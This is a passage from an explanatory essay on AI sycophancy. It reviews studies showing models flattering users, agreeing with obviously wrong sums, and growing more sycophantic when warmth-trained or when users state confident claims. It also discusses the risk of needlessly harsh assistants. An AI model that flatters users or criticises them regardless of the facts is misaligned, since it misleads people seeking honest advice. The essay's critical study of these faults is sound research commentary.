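The researchers point out that much else changed between the two models, so they can't tell how much the new training contributed. Their choice of conversations may also exaggerate the progress. If the earlier models failed on those conversations partly by chance, a new model would look better on them even without better training.

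Anthropic trains Claude to follow the constitution, so if Claude misinterprets it, the mistake may affect both the replies and the grader's judgments of them. A reply can also appear to follow a principle without doing so. *SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which sycophantic replies presented as neutral reasoning changed people's moral decisions.

Anthropic says the purpose of this work is to protect users' well-being, but it measured sycophancy. It acknowledges that transcripts don't show what people did with the advice, and suggests interviewing users afterwards. With those interviews, it could check whether less sycophantic advice leaves users better off.

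### Can an assistant be warm and accurate?

Most of these targets assume that an assistant can be kind without being wrong. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, also led by Ibrahim and published in Nature in 2026, examines this assumption. Warmth training made models less reliable and more sycophantic, as the title of the 2025 version states. The researchers instructed a model to make replies warmer while preserving every factual detail, so false statements in the rewritten replies probably didn't cause the harm. Models may instead have learned that a warm speaker avoids contradicting people, since warmth and agreement often go together in human writing.

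The experiment's instructions combined validating feelings with reassurance, encouragement and the manner of a close friend, so the result doesn't show which of these caused the harm, or that all warmth would. A developer might avoid the problem by rewarding accuracy and warmth together, since a reply can be friendly and still disagree with the user, as in the quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

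Users may not want extreme flattery. Yu and Rau showed about 1,000 people fictional conflicts at work or in private life, each followed by an AI's reply at one of five levels of affirmation. Critical replies challenged the user, neutral ones took no side, and affirmative ones gave polite, limited support. Sycophantic replies took the user's side and praised them, and the most extreme replies glorified them.

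People trusted the AI more and saw it as more competent when its replies were neutral or affirmative than when they were critical or sycophantic. They mostly found the affirmative replies warmest, except in personal conflicts about relationships, where perceived warmth rose again for the most extreme flattery.

If these results hold for real conversations, training assistants for approval would push them towards moderate support on most topics, and the risk of flattery would be highest in quarrels with friends and partners. That fits Anthropic's finding that sycophancy was more common in conversations about relationships than in guidance conversations overall. But the participants had no stake in the conflicts, and they might have been less critical of flattery about their own.

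Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study most often preferred the sycophantic chatbot, but Ibrahim and colleagues defined sycophancy differently from Yu and Rau. They counted any active affirmation of a user's views and reasoning, which would include some replies that Yu and Rau call affirmative. Both findings could hold if people like being supported but dislike being glorified.

### Reducing sycophancy without a new target

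Developers can also reduce sycophancy without measuring welfare. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether the form of a user's message affects how sycophantic the reply is. The researchers wrote 40 questions on debatable subjects and turned each into ten matching claims, some plain and others with "I believe" or "I am convinced". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all the questions and claims.

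The models were hardly sycophantic when answering questions. When they responded to claims, their sycophancy scores were higher by 24 percentage points of the scale. The scores rose further when the user sounded more certain or wrote in the first person. A student who writes "My friend deserved it" is therefore likely to get a more sycophantic reply than one who asks "Did my friend deserve it?"

The researchers then had a model turn each claim into a question before answering. The table shows estimated sycophancy on their statistical model's scale, where lower is better.

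| Instruction | Estimated sycophancy |
| --- | --- |
| Reply as usual | 1.13 |
| Reply without being sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Turn the claim into a question, then answer it | 0.16 |
| Answer a question that another model has made from the claim | −0.55 |

Rewriting the claim as a question worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and users can do it themselves. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded the replies. A question also contains no opinion for a reply to agree with, which alone may have lowered the sycophancy scores. The topics had no clear right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the replies became more accurate. Rewriting could also do harm in a personal conversation. If a model turns "I feel awful, but my friend deserved it" into a question about the friend, the assistant may never see that the student feels awful.

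An older method changes the training data. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that Google's PaLM models would agree with obviously wrong sums when a user did, even though they could recognise the mistake. Further training on artificial examples reduced this. It worked best when the researchers left out examples in which the model didn't know whether the claim was true. This seriously limits the method's use for personal advice, because an assistant that has heard one side of a quarrel usually doesn't know who is right.

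### The right to choose comfort

Someone who has had a miserable day may want comfort and know that it is only comfort. If developers train her assistant to help users repair friendships or improve essays, it may give her a lesson she didn't ask for. Critics could fairly call this paternalism, since the developers would be overriding her choice for her own good.

OpenAI takes this objection seriously in its new Spec, which warns that a model undermines a person's agency when it privately decides what they "really" want. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction as her decision. In Mowshowitz's summary, the AI should warn people who are making a mistake and then let them make it.

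The objection is strong against an assistant that refuses to comfort people, but much weaker against a change in what it does by default. Approval-based training doesn't simply give users what they choose, because the assistant learns from other people's ratings. Users also can't choose flattery over honesty if they don't know they are being flattered, and most novices in one experiment did not notice that their assistant was sycophantic. The assistant could ask a user whether she wants comfort or an opinion. If she wants comfort, it can tell her truthfully that anyone would be upset. If she wants it to argue her side, she at least knows that it is doing so at her request.

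### Who decides what makes a user better off?

Experts disagree about what counts as a benefit. One woman with a chatbot partner said it made her more confident but less interested in her friends. A company training an assistant for users' welfare would have to decide whether to count that as a success, and in doing so it would be deciding how millions of people ought to live.

In *Our approach to the model spec* (March 2026), OpenAI raises the related worry that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It prefers models that follow a chain of instructions from the company, developers and users.

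Developers can avoid some of this by letting the user judge the result. With hindsight ratings, she decides whether she regrets what she did. An assistant could also ask at the start what she hopes will change, then ask later whether it did. This works less well when her aim changes or when she wants something harmful to others. The friend she shouted at cannot rate the advice, and a target based only on the user's welfare could reward advice that helps her but harms the friend. Principles that mention other people are one remedy, since a grader can apply them without hearing from the friend.

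Training on approval also relies on a view of what is good for a user. It treats her reaction to a reply as the thing to improve, and few people would defend that as an account of her welfare.

### Privacy

To learn whether a user's quarrel with a friend ended well, a developer has to keep a record of it and contact the user again. The user's answers would also reveal something about the friend, who never agreed to take part. People may tell a chatbot about an affair or an illness because they expect nobody to follow up.

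This is a good reason not to collect such data from everyone, but a developer could still measure welfare with volunteers who agree in advance to answer questions a month later, and delete the conversations once the study ends. With 390 people per version, the study could detect an effect of 0.2. Volunteers may differ from other users, and those most ashamed of what they discussed are probably the least likely to join. Simulated results need no follow-up data, but somebody still has to check the simulation against what happens to real users.

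### Needless harshness

Developers who penalise endorsement could end up with an assistant that criticises everyone. Such an assistant would be no more honest than a flattering one, because its responses would not depend on the facts either. It would unfairly criticise users who had behaved well, and it might drive others away, since people in Naveed and Fain's experiment were less satisfied with the accuracy-first chatbot.

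Measures of sycophancy can easily miss an assistant that is too hard on people. Anthropic's classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position under challenge, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. An overly harsh assistant could pass most of these checks. To catch this fault, developers need test cases in which the user is right, and they need to count unjustified criticism as a failure, just like unjustified praise. Versions of the same quarrel in which only the facts differ would be especially useful. The assistant should be more willing to take the student's side if her friend mocked her for failing the exam than if the friend only suggested starting revision earlier.
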